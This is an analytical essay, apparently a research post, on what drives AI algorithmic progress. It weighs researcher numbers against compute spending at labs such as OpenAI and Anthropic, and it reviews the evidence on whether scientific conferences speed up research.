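Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, took a longer view and put people and computers into a single equation:

Y = c × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, and K is the stock of computing hardware in the United States, measured in calculations per second. L is the number of Americans employed as computer scientists or systems analysts, and c is a scaling constant. Under this equation, doubling the workforce raises output by 74%, while doubling the hardware raises it by 15%.

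They compared the equation with six kinds of output. Papers and patents on AI doubled about every ten years. Scores on AI tests, including an index they built from 8,858 task-dataset combinations, doubled every two and a half to three years. Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the test scores, which fits the doubling time of 2.8 years in Stanford HAI's figures. The equation followed all six series reasonably well, with one adjustable number for each.

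The good fit is less informative than it looks because all the series rise over time, and many smoothly rising curves would fit them about as well. Douglas and Verstyuk took the weight of 0.8 on people from the share of income that American research firms spend on pay, not from a comparison of researchers with results. In a competitive market with constant returns to scale, each input's share of income equals its contribution to output, so 0.8 is the right weight if those conditions hold. Their conclusion that extra researchers "translate almost fully into research output" therefore follows from an assumption about wages, and the history of AI neither confirms nor refutes it.

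Their explanation of the ten-year doubling time leaves little growth for a larger workforce to explain. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, and with a weight of 0.2 in the equation, that alone would double output every ten years, which is all the growth in papers and patents. If the workforce had also grown by 3% a year, output would have doubled every seven and a half years under the equation. The data are noisy enough to hide such a difference, but they give no sign that workforce growth was necessary.

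Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers as research output, while Ho and Whitfill use them to measure research effort. If every researcher wrote two papers a year, the number of papers would track the number of researchers perfectly even if nobody discovered anything. Test scores measure output better, but apart from chess, the scores cover only about a decade, and new tests keep replacing old ones.

Douglas and Verstyuk had a good reason not to estimate the weight from their own data. Economists have known since Marschak and Andrews (1944) that managers hire more people when work is going well, so comparing hiring with results would credit new staff with the success that led to their being hired. Taking the weight from pay avoids this bias but leaves untested whether more researchers produce more progress.

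### Does effort cause progress or follow it?

Progress attracts researchers, so growth in their numbers is partly a result of the improvement it is supposed to explain. Suppose that researchers contribute nothing, that better chips produce all the measured progress, and that each 1% rise in efficiency brings in η% more researchers. Both series would grow exponentially, and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of researchers would give 1/η, even though the true effect of researchers is zero.

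For computer vision, the division gives 1.45. We would get this result if r were 1.45, but also if η were 0.69 and the researchers achieved nothing. The second case is absurd, since people plainly did invent better methods. But the division would also give 1.45 anywhere between the two, where researchers cause some of the progress and all of it attracts more researchers, and the truth could be any of these cases.

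The chess study relies on variation from year to year to test whether progress is faster when effort is higher. This can mislead if a breakthrough raises both. Suppose a field normally improves by 10% a year, but by 20% in years when a breakthrough arrives from outside the field. The excitement in those years raises the number of active researchers from 1,000 to 1,200. An analyst would see 20% more researchers and twice the rate of progress, and would conclude that λ is about 3.8, even if the newcomers had no effect.

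The opposite bias is also possible. A company may put more staff on a problem because it is stuck, which would make extra researchers appear to slow progress. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that either bias could have affected their chess result, and that correcting for it might overturn their finding that effort matters.

Checking which came first doesn't settle the matter either, because students and investors may enter a field before an advance they expect. If progress speeds up after the number of researchers rises, the researchers may have caused the speedup, or they may have expected it.

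### What would isolate the effect

Economists usually solve this problem by finding an "instrument", something that changes the number of researchers but has no other effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but couldn't find a convincing candidate with enough data. For AI research, the most promising option is probably a sudden change in visa rules made for reasons unrelated to AI.

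The effect on the whole field would be hard to detect. If λ is 0.7 and efficiency triples every year, a rule that added 10% to the number of researchers would at first raise the yearly gain from 3-fold to about 3.24-fold, an increase far smaller than the disagreement over the present rate. Even if half of all AI researchers stopped work at once, the yearly gain would fall only to about twofold, still within the range that Ho thinks possible today. Detecting the effect would require better measures of efficiency or a comparison between smaller groups.

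One could compare subfields, since a visa rule would cause some to lose many more researchers than others. If progress slowed in the subfields that lost the most people and continued elsewhere, the loss of researchers would be the most likely cause. The comparison would probably understate the importance of researchers, however, because methods spread freely between subfields. The loss of a good idea in computer vision would eventually slow language research too, which would shrink the measured difference between the two.

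Allocating researchers at random would give cleaner evidence. Doctoral programmes in computing turn away most applicants, so a funder could offer extra places to research groups chosen by lottery. It could then compare how much the groups with and without extra places reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed score on the same task. The lottery would keep promising groups from attracting more of the extra people. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar experiment with computing budgets, which are easier to allocate at random than researchers.

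A small trial would still not measure the effect of crowding. A group with two extra members might find in March what a rival would have found in June, which would count as a success in the trial although the field had gained only three months. If every group received two extra members, many would duplicate one another's work and the average benefit would shrink. The return measured in a trial is therefore likely to be higher than the return to doubling the field.

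Stockfish may be the easiest place to start. Its testing network already records every day's tests, and its maintainers could raise or lower the number of tests in randomly chosen months and measure how quickly the program improved. Because the months would be chosen at random, volunteers' enthusiasm after a breakthrough could not explain the result. To learn the effect of adding developers, the maintainers would also have to vary the number of developers, which is much harder with volunteers than varying the number of tests.

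## How much of the progress is due to people and how much to computing power?

Researcher numbers and computing power have grown together, so it is hard to separate their effects on AI progress. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between late 2022 and 2025, while its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year. If most of the progress came from computing power, the feedback from hiring would be weak even if every advance in AI attracted many new people.

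### A team with ideas but no machines

Suppose ten researchers each think of one experiment a week and have enough machines to run all ten. Half their ideas work, so they make five improvements a week. Their employer then hires ten more people but buys no machines. The team now has twenty ideas a week but can still test only ten, and if nobody can tell the good ideas from the bad ones in advance, it still makes five improvements. People and machines are complements here, because more of one is of little use without more of the other.

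Now suppose that the recruits check ideas on paper and throw out every bad one. The team tests the ten good ideas on the same machines and makes ten improvements. Judgement can therefore substitute for computing power, at least up to a point. Ten more recruits would add nothing, because the machines can test only ten ideas a week and all ten are already good.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a firm raises its compute per researcher by σ%. People and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how research effort changes when a company adds staff but no compute, assuming initial weights of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for people (Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI).

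| σ | Research effort with twice the staff | Research effort with ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 2.1 times |
| 2.58 | 1.30 times | 3.2 times |

The value of σ makes little difference to the effect of doubling the staff, unless it is close to zero. It matters much more for very large increases, such as those AI systems doing research might bring.

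### Do leading companies swap machines for people?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and assembled four kinds of data:

- Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
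- Pay came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.
- The price of compute came from cloud rental rates for the chips that each company was probably using.
- Training compute came from Epoch AI's database of models. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for experimental compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year.

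In their first version, they compared compute per employee with the price of compute relative to pay and estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the relative price of compute raises compute per employee about sixfold, so people and compute would be strong substitutes.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw compute. Larger models may need larger experiments to produce useful results, so the same chips could then run fewer experiments. They therefore divided experimental compute by training compute, which gives the number of full-size training runs that the experimental compute could support. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra people achieve nothing without extra experiments.

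The results differ depending on whether they use the price of raw compute or the price of a full-size experiment. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace people. But models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so full-size experiments became more expensive relative to pay. Since companies still spent a growing share on compute, they probably can't replace it with people.

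Whitfill and Wu give a reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate. But the second version depends more on the weakest data. Setting experimental compute at a third of training compute makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. The equation then tests only whether companies with equally large training runs hired fewer people when pay rose relative to the price of compute. They didn't, but 27 observations are weak evidence that people and experiments are perfect complements.

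The results hardly changed when Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations without the 2024 data, with DeepMind alone, and with local wages in place of the companies' own pay. The first calculation was less stable in two other checks. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave a σ of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't rule out a value below 1. A different method of pricing compute gave 0.89, which would make people and compute weak complements.

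### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

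These final training runs cost about $500 million in total. The other nine-tenths of the research budget went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, similarly found that final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts.

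Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier could need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and three companies are too few to settle it. The OpenAI finding also casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiments use only a third as much compute as training. If that assumption is wrong, it would bias their estimates if the true ratio changed as the companies grew, but not if it stayed constant.

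Heavy spending on experiments doesn't show how much researchers could achieve with fewer experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 that came closer to this question. The interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies of each employee worked 30 times as fast as a human, a 900-fold increase in research labour, while compute kept growing at its recent pace. The last column of the table converts each answer into the effect of one doubling of labour, assuming every doubling has the same effect.

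| Researcher | Normal time for the progress | Time in the scenario | Speed-up | Effect of one doubling of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times | 7–10% faster |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times | 13% faster |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times | 36% faster |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times | 10–13% faster |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times | 18–26% faster |

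A weight of 0.33 on people implies that doubling the staff raises research effort by 26%. Most of the interviewees' answers imply a smaller increase, though the conversion is crude. The first doubling would probably help more than the tenth, so these averages may understate the value of hiring more people today. On the other hand, copies who think 30 times as fast are more useful than 30 times as many people, because they can finish sequential steps sooner.

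Most of the interviewees named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that the queue of experiments was already too long for the available compute. In small experiments, however, coding takes up most of the time, so more labour would allow many more of them. One researcher estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed them up by 5%, while another said tenfold. Forethought's interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and consider them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

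### Methods that pay off at scale

Small experiments can't replace large ones if a method works only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which helps GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and recorded how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. With published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total at small scale was still under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for 2012 to 2023.

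The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one and about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to 352-fold at the scale of 2023, for an early transformer with a poor balance between model size and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment. If transformers were ten times further ahead of LSTMs at 2025's scale than at 2018's, and nobody had a new idea in between, the usual measure would still show a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or about 39% a year, even though all of it came from buying chips.

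The transformer and the extra chips multiplied each other's effects, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between people and computing power. We can still ask what would happen if either the number of researchers or the amount of computing power stopped growing.

People's contribution looks larger when the scale is fixed. Nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2, costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests this 600-fold saving could combine a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from better engineering and eightfold from better data. On that breakdown, people's work on methods, engineering and data accounts for a 100-fold saving. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and did only a quick check, so the individual numbers are guesses.

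If many of the best methods show their value only at scale, extra researchers will miss some of them unless they also have extra chips. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that limits on compute could prevent people from discovering efficient methods as well as from using them. This matters for anyone who treats conference attendance as a measure of research effort, because most AI publications come from outside industry, and few of their authors are likely to have enough computing power for a frontier experiment.

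### The quarter that comes from people

Ho and Whitfill's company-based estimate roughly indicates what would happen if one input stopped growing. It combines four numbers for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means that efficiency triples each year.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth in spending on computing power | 1.3 |
| Growth in staff | 0.85 |
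| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 |
| Compute's weight in research effort | 0.67 |

The growth in research effort is the weighted average of the growth in its two inputs:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15

Staff growth contributes 0.28 of the 1.15 growth in research effort, or 24%. Returns to research, r, are the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in effort, or 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96. Ignoring compute and dividing 1.1 by staff growth alone would give 1.3, and would credit people with much of the progress that came from compute.

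Under these numbers, efficiency would still grow 2.3-fold a year in the long run if OpenAI stopped hiring but kept buying compute at the same pace. If it kept hiring and stopped buying compute, efficiency would grow only about 1.3-fold a year.

The strength of the loop through people follows in three steps:

1. A 1% increase in staff raises research effort by 0.33%, and efficiency by 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32%.
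2. If AI progress caused all of the hiring, the recruitment response, η, would be 0.85 / 1.1 = 0.77.
3. The loop strength is 0.32 × 0.77 = 0.24.

This is the same as people's share of the growth in research effort, because the growth rate of efficiency cancels out, so the disagreement about whether efficiency rises twofold or fiftyfold a year doesn't affect the result. With a loop strength of 0.24, a scheme that added 10% to the number of researchers would eventually increase it by about 13% in total. If progress caused only half of the hiring, the strength would be 0.12 and the total increase about 11%.

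The result is nearly the same for Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the company's headcount grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose 4.9-fold in a year, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. With the same weights, people account for 23% of the growth in research effort.

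### What could overturn the estimate

The weight given to compute matters most. Ho and Whitfill estimated it from OpenAI's spending, assuming, as Douglas and Verstyuk did, that an input's share of costs reflects its contribution. They first compared $1 billion of research compute with $700 million of salaries in 2024, which gave compute a 59% share. When they added stock awards and other research spending and counted only research staff, the share rose to about 75%. Their weight of 0.67 is the average of the two.

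Later evidence broadly supports it. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Subtracting final training runs, at the shares Denain and Wu found, leaves compute with a weight of about 70% at both companies. That weight would be higher if the staff figures covered only researchers.

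| Assumption | People's share of growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| Compute's weight is 0.59 | 31% |
| Compute's weight is 0.67 | 24% |
| Compute's weight is 0.75 | 18% |
| Compute's weight is 0.67, and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year | 21% |
| Compute's weight is 0.2, as Douglas and Verstyuk assume for AI research since the 1970s | 72% |
| Compute's weight is 0.67, but researcher numbers grow only as fast as NeurIPS attendance since 2010 | 7% |

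Spending may also be a poor guide to what each input contributes. Anthropic told investors that it operates in a "compute-constrained environment". A company that can't buy all the compute it wants at the going price would get more from extra compute than its spending suggests, which would make people's share smaller than 24%. Hiring also takes up the time of experienced staff, who must find, train and manage the newcomers. If this limits hiring, an extra researcher is worth more than her pay, and people's share is larger.

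The calculation also assumes that growth has settled at its long-run rate. Under that assumption the answer can't exceed 1, so the calculation can't test whether a loop could sustain acceleration by itself. If efficiency has yet to respond fully to the recent surge in spending, the true r is above 0.96. But r would have to be about 4 for the loop through people to reach a strength of 1, well above the estimates of 1.3 to 1.9 from paper counts. The true r could also be lower than 0.96. If half of the measured growth in efficiency came directly from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest it might have, r would be 0.48 and the loop strength at most 0.12.

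The weights may also change over time. If OpenAI's compute and staff kept growing at these rates for five years, compute per employee would rise about 9.5-fold. With a σ of 2.58, the weight on people would fall from 33% to 11%. With a σ of 0.5, people would become the scarce input and their weight would rise to 82%, but neither of Whitfill and Wu's main results supports that value. In their second version, the number of full-size experiments stays constant while the staff grows, so experiments are the scarce input and extra people add almost nothing.

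Besides its own staff and chips, OpenAI's progress also depends on ideas from universities, where both researcher numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly. Academic research relies less on compute, so including it would give people more weight in the estimate but lower the growth rate of researcher numbers, and the net effect is unclear. The estimate also leaves out AI systems that do research, which now write much of the code at leading companies.

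### The loop through money

Progress also brings in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. If AI progress caused all of the growth in OpenAI's compute spending, the same calculation would put the strength of this loop at 0.87 / 1.15 = 0.76. This is an upper bound, about three times the one for the loop through people.

The two ceilings add up to 1 because growth can be steady with no outside push only if the loops' total strength is exactly 1. The true total depends on how much of the spending and hiring resulted from AI progress. If half of each did, the total strength would be 0.5, and the loops together would double the effect of any outside push.

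Anthropic's accounts show the feedback loop in which revenue pays for more computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while its total compute bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Serving customers took at most 27% of the later bill. Until recently, investors covered the gap between revenue and costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, so by then customers were paying for its research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

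It is harder to tell how much of this spending is due to algorithmic progress. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it used in early 2026 reflect what its managers expected in late 2024 or early 2025. Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic, also have their own reason to fund it, because they sell it computing power and part of what they invest can come back to them as sales. Customers pay for better models whether the improvement comes from new methods or from larger training runs. Larger models can therefore earn revenue that pays for still larger ones, even if nobody finds a better method.

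The feedback loop through money also depends on continued sales growth. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, and about half is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Revenue grew by another 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz describes as a slowdown.

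The supply of chips limits how fast the AI industry as a whole can add computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A leading company can grow this fast for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, Epoch AI argues, the whole industry would have to build computing capacity faster than it does now, though its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it can't, extra revenue will mostly raise the price of chips, much as extra research funding raises scientists' pay.

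## Do conferences themselves speed up research?

Rising conference attendance may only reflect the growth of AI research, or it may also help speed it up. It is hard to tell which, because people who go to conferences tend to publish more, know more colleagues and look harder for collaborators than people who don't, so they would probably achieve more even without the meeting. To measure a conference's effect, a study needs people who missed all or part of it for reasons unrelated to their research.

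### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac stopped

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The association had already published the programme, so economists could later see who would have taken part.

*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) compared these people with participants in the association's three previous meetings. It also tracked participants in the Midwest Political Science Association's meetings, which went ahead every April from 2009 to 2012. If collaboration fell among people due to attend the cancelled 2012 meeting but not among that year's Midwest participants, the cancellation was probably the cause. The data cover 17,467 academics and about 86 million possible pairs of co-authors. The study counted only working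 papers that appeared at least a year after a meeting and articles that appeared more than two years after it, because earlier work had probably begun before the meeting.

| Later co-author | Share of participants with one | Effect of the cancellation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any other participant | 15.6% | −2.4 |
| Participant from the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 (not significant) |
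| Participant from another institution | 12.1% | −2.2 |
| Participant on the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 |
| Participant on a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 (not significant) |

The 2.4-point fall is a drop of about 16%. The meeting seems mainly to have connected people who worked on similar subjects at different universities. The result for people on the same theme is less reliable than it looks, because the fall was half as large and not statistically significant among those whose role in the programme guaranteed they would attend.

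In total, the cancellation led to about 76 fewer collaborating pairs, or one for every 55 people on the programme. Participants published slightly fewer papers with one another and slightly more with outsiders. The change in their total output was close to zero, but the estimate is imprecise. Participants had published about 0.5 papers every two years before the meetings, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.05 papers to a gain of 0.03, so the cancellation could have reduced their output by up to a tenth.

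The cancellation may have reduced the quality of joint papers more than their number. When people from the cancelled meeting did publish together, their articles appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average and were 9 percentage points less likely to appear in the top quarter of journals. Campos and colleagues think conferences help people find better-matched co-authors outside their usual circle.

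The cancellation also made papers on the programme less likely to be cited. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (De Leon and McQuillin, 2020) followed 29,142 papers from the same two series of meetings. Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. The estimates imply that this would have been about 5.7 percentage points higher if the meeting had gone ahead. Each paper also had around five fewer downloads, when the average was nine. The effect was clearest for less established authors, who seem to have gained mostly from feedback that helped them finish the paper. But there was no reliable effect on a paper's chance of reaching five citations within four years. Algorithmic progress probably depends heavily on a few influential papers, so a conference that helps obscure work get its first citation may do little to speed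 up that progress.

### Strangers in the same room

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that randomly determined which researchers would meet. Harvard offered grants of $50,000 for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events and name at least one co-investigator. The organisers assigned the 402 participants to 12 rooms, where they spent 90 minutes showing one another posters of their ideas. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people from different rooms could still read about each other's work.

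Two researchers from the same room had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, 75% higher than the 0.16% chance for two from different rooms. There were only about 6,500 same-room pairs, so meeting led to about 18 joint applications instead of ten. The confidence interval for the increase is wide, from close to zero to 112%. The experiment ended with the applications, so it can't show whether the new teams did better research than the researchers would have done otherwise.

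The Gordon Research Conferences are small scientific meetings that bring 80 to 150 people to a remote site for a week. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, matched 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences on biology between 1992 and 1995 with similar scientists who hadn't. Collaboration with other attendees rose by 9.4% among attendees with no earlier ties to the group and by 19.5% among those who already had such ties. But attendees' collaborations overall rose by only 2.1%, which was not statistically significant. As with the political scientists, the conferences seem to have changed whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated.

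These estimates depend heavily on how Chai and Freeman corrected for scientists choosing whether to attend. They predicted attendance from distance, career stage and similarity to the typical attendee, which works only if these factors affect collaboration solely through attendance. Career stage probably affects it directly, since younger scientists are still building their networks. Without the correction, the estimated increase in collaboration among people with no earlier ties was roughly tenfold instead of 9.4%. When Chai and Freeman analysed all attendees together, collaboration between them fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8%.

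Meeting in person may also have a lasting effect on what scientists read. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* examines scientists who served together on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health. They cited one another more often for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. Reviewers for AI conferences get less of this benefit because they work online and mostly don't know each other's names.

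### When the paper is online before the talk

Political scientists in 2012 often went to meetings to hear about work that wasn't yet in print, and biologists did the same. One scientist Chai and Freeman interviewed heard about microRNAs, short molecules that help control genes, in a railway station on the way to a conference, well before anyone had published on them.

AI researchers usually post their papers online before presenting them at a conference. In June 2017, Google researchers released the paper that introduced the transformer. They presented it at NeurIPS that December, so other teams had six months to use the idea before the meeting. Reviewers have also accepted the main programme's papers before the conference, which leaves little room for comments there to improve them. Workshops are an exception because they often include unfinished work. For the main programme, the benefit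 that de Leon and McQuillin found for less established authors should therefore be smaller in AI, and any remaining effect probably comes from drawing attention to papers that people could already read.

That effect can still be large in relative terms. In *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022) studied 25 computer science conferences where attendees used an app called Confer to mark the talks they wanted to see. Sometimes two of these talks were scheduled at the same time, so a user could not attend both, although both papers were available online. They checked whether users later cited the papers from clashing talks less often, allowing for each paper's general popularity and each user's citing habits. The table shows their estimates, based on 83,726 choices by 2,481 users.

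| Years after the conference | Users who cite the paper without seeing the talk | Extra if they could see the talk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 2.2 |
| 9 | 5.3% | 1.2 (not significant) |

The gap was still 2.2 points after eight years. If talks only helped people learn sooner what they would have found anyway, it should have shrunk as everyone else caught up. The nine-year figure comes only from the earliest conferences, so it is weak evidence. Attendees also cited papers that they hadn't marked but that shared a session with one they had. Within two years, the chance of this rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, and such unplanned discoveries made up 30.5% of the total effect.

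The effect is small in absolute terms. The estimates imply about 1,345 extra citations within two years, or roughly one for every two users. The gains came almost entirely from papers close to the user's own earlier work. A conference may therefore show specialists what they have missed in their own area but do little to spread ideas between areas. If so, the language researchers who adopted residual connections from computer vision probably learned about them in some other way.

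Most of the data came from two conferences on how people use computers, so the results may not apply directly to NeurIPS. AI researchers might benefit more, because they have so much to read. Reading the abstract of every paper NeurIPS accepted in 2025, at one a minute, would take 88 hours. But most NeurIPS authors present posters, and a visitor can look at several posters in the time one talk takes.

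### The online years

Teplitskiy and colleagues compared people who saw a talk with people at the same conference who missed it. Their later article, *Does anyone learn anything new at conferences?* (2023), left open whether online meetings could provide the same benefits. The *Report on the Future of Conferences* (2023) states, as an opinion and not a measured result, that meeting in person is still better for developing ideas and partnerships.

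The big AI conferences went online in 2020 and 2021, but it is hard to isolate how this affected research. Attendance surged, so thousands of people gained access to talks just as regular attendees lost their conversations in the corridors. The pandemic also closed offices, universities and schools. The pause in the growth of NeurIPS submissions until 2022 could equally reflect a shortage of new collaborations or two years of disrupted work. Measures of algorithmic efficiency are too uncertain to show whether the loss of in-person conferences slowed progress. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, so AI could evidently keep improving quickly for a couple of years without large in-person meetings.

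Comparing cohorts of students might be more informative. Chai and Freeman found that junior attendees were 64% more likely than senior ones to form collaborations at a conference. If meetings matter in AI, people who began a doctorate in 2020 should have fewer co-authors outside their own university than people who began in 2016. Laboratory closures would also have reduced collaboration within universities, so the ratio of outside to inside co-authors would be a better measure than the total.

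### Conferences as hiring markets

Companies use AI conferences to recruit as well as to learn. In 2017, 84 sponsors paid NeurIPS $1.76 million, about twice the previous year's total. For *Like Stars*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) interviewed company representatives at NeurIPS 2019 and at a computer vision meeting in 2018. They found that human resources and marketing staff ran the sponsorship and spent much of their effort telling people about jobs. They estimate that Google's participation in NeurIPS 2017 cost about $260,000, including a $40,000 sponsorship and the time of the scientists behind its 75 papers. At the average salary they assume, that sum would pay one employee for about two years.

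Baruffaldi and Poege studied what companies gain from taking part in conferences. Using data on 6,846 computer science conferences from 1996 to 2010 and the 4,800 companies that took part, they checked whether a company's patents later cited papers from conferences it had joined. Companies choose conferences that already interest them, so a simple comparison could mislead. Baruffaldi and Poege therefore used airline routes as an instrument. Scientists with a direct flight to a conference are more likely to present there, and airlines don't plan routes around a particular company's interests. If a direct flight makes a company more likely to cite the papers those scientists present at its conferences, the conference itself is the likely reason.

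On average, a company had a 0.17% chance of citing a given paper in a patent within five years. Presentation at the same conference raised this by 0.12 percentage points in the simple comparison and by 0.30 points in the one based on flights, though the second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.53 points). Companies that presented a single paper without sponsoring the event had no measurable gain, nor did those that sponsored it without presenting a paper. Collaboration and hiring also increased, but mostly or only among companies that took part intensively. The effects were also larger when the scientists were more productive.

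For AI, this suggests that conferences mainly help strong companies and well-known researchers find one another. But the data end in 2010, before the AI boom and before computer scientists routinely posted papers online, so conferences may have less effect on learning now. Recruitment probably depends less than learning does on whether papers are online, because employers still have to judge the person.

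Better recruitment could speed up research by placing people where they are most useful, even if it adds no one to the field. But the evidence that hiring needs conferences is mixed. Universities also used the political scientists' meeting to hold first interviews for jobs. When the association cancelled it in 2012, candidates were as likely to find academic posts as in the years before and after, although slightly more took temporary research posts and slightly fewer joined a faculty. Employers and candidates evidently found other ways to meet. Leading AI companies have even more reason to do so, since they pay far more to attract the people they want.

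### Does a larger conference help more?

Growing attendance may not speed up progress even if conferences make researchers more productive, because people can talk to only so many others in a week. If each attendee had useful conversations with 50 others, the chance of talking to any particular attendee would have been 3.7% at NeurIPS in 2010, with 1,354 attendees, and 0.2% in 2025, with about 26,400. A larger conference has more potential collaborators, but the Harvard experiment suggests that researchers struggle to find one another even in a group of about 400 from related institutions. NeurIPS reduces this problem by holding many smaller workshops, though conferences of a few hundred people could do the same.

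Under the law of idea production, a one-time gain in researchers' productivity raises efficiency but not its long-run growth rate. If conferences make every researcher 2% more productive, research effort is permanently 2% higher, and with an r of 1.4, efficiency ends up about 2.8% higher than it would have been. If efficiency doubles every nine months, that puts the field about 11 days ahead. Even a 20% gain in productivity would put it only a little over three months ahead. To raise the growth rate permanently, conferences would have to add more to each person's productivity every year, and nothing in these studies suggests that they do.

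Conferences could still strengthen the feedback loop by drawing people into the field who would otherwise have chosen different work. The effect would grow with attendance if each conference persuaded a fixed share of its attendees to stay in the field. None of the studies measures this effect, because they follow people who were already researchers.

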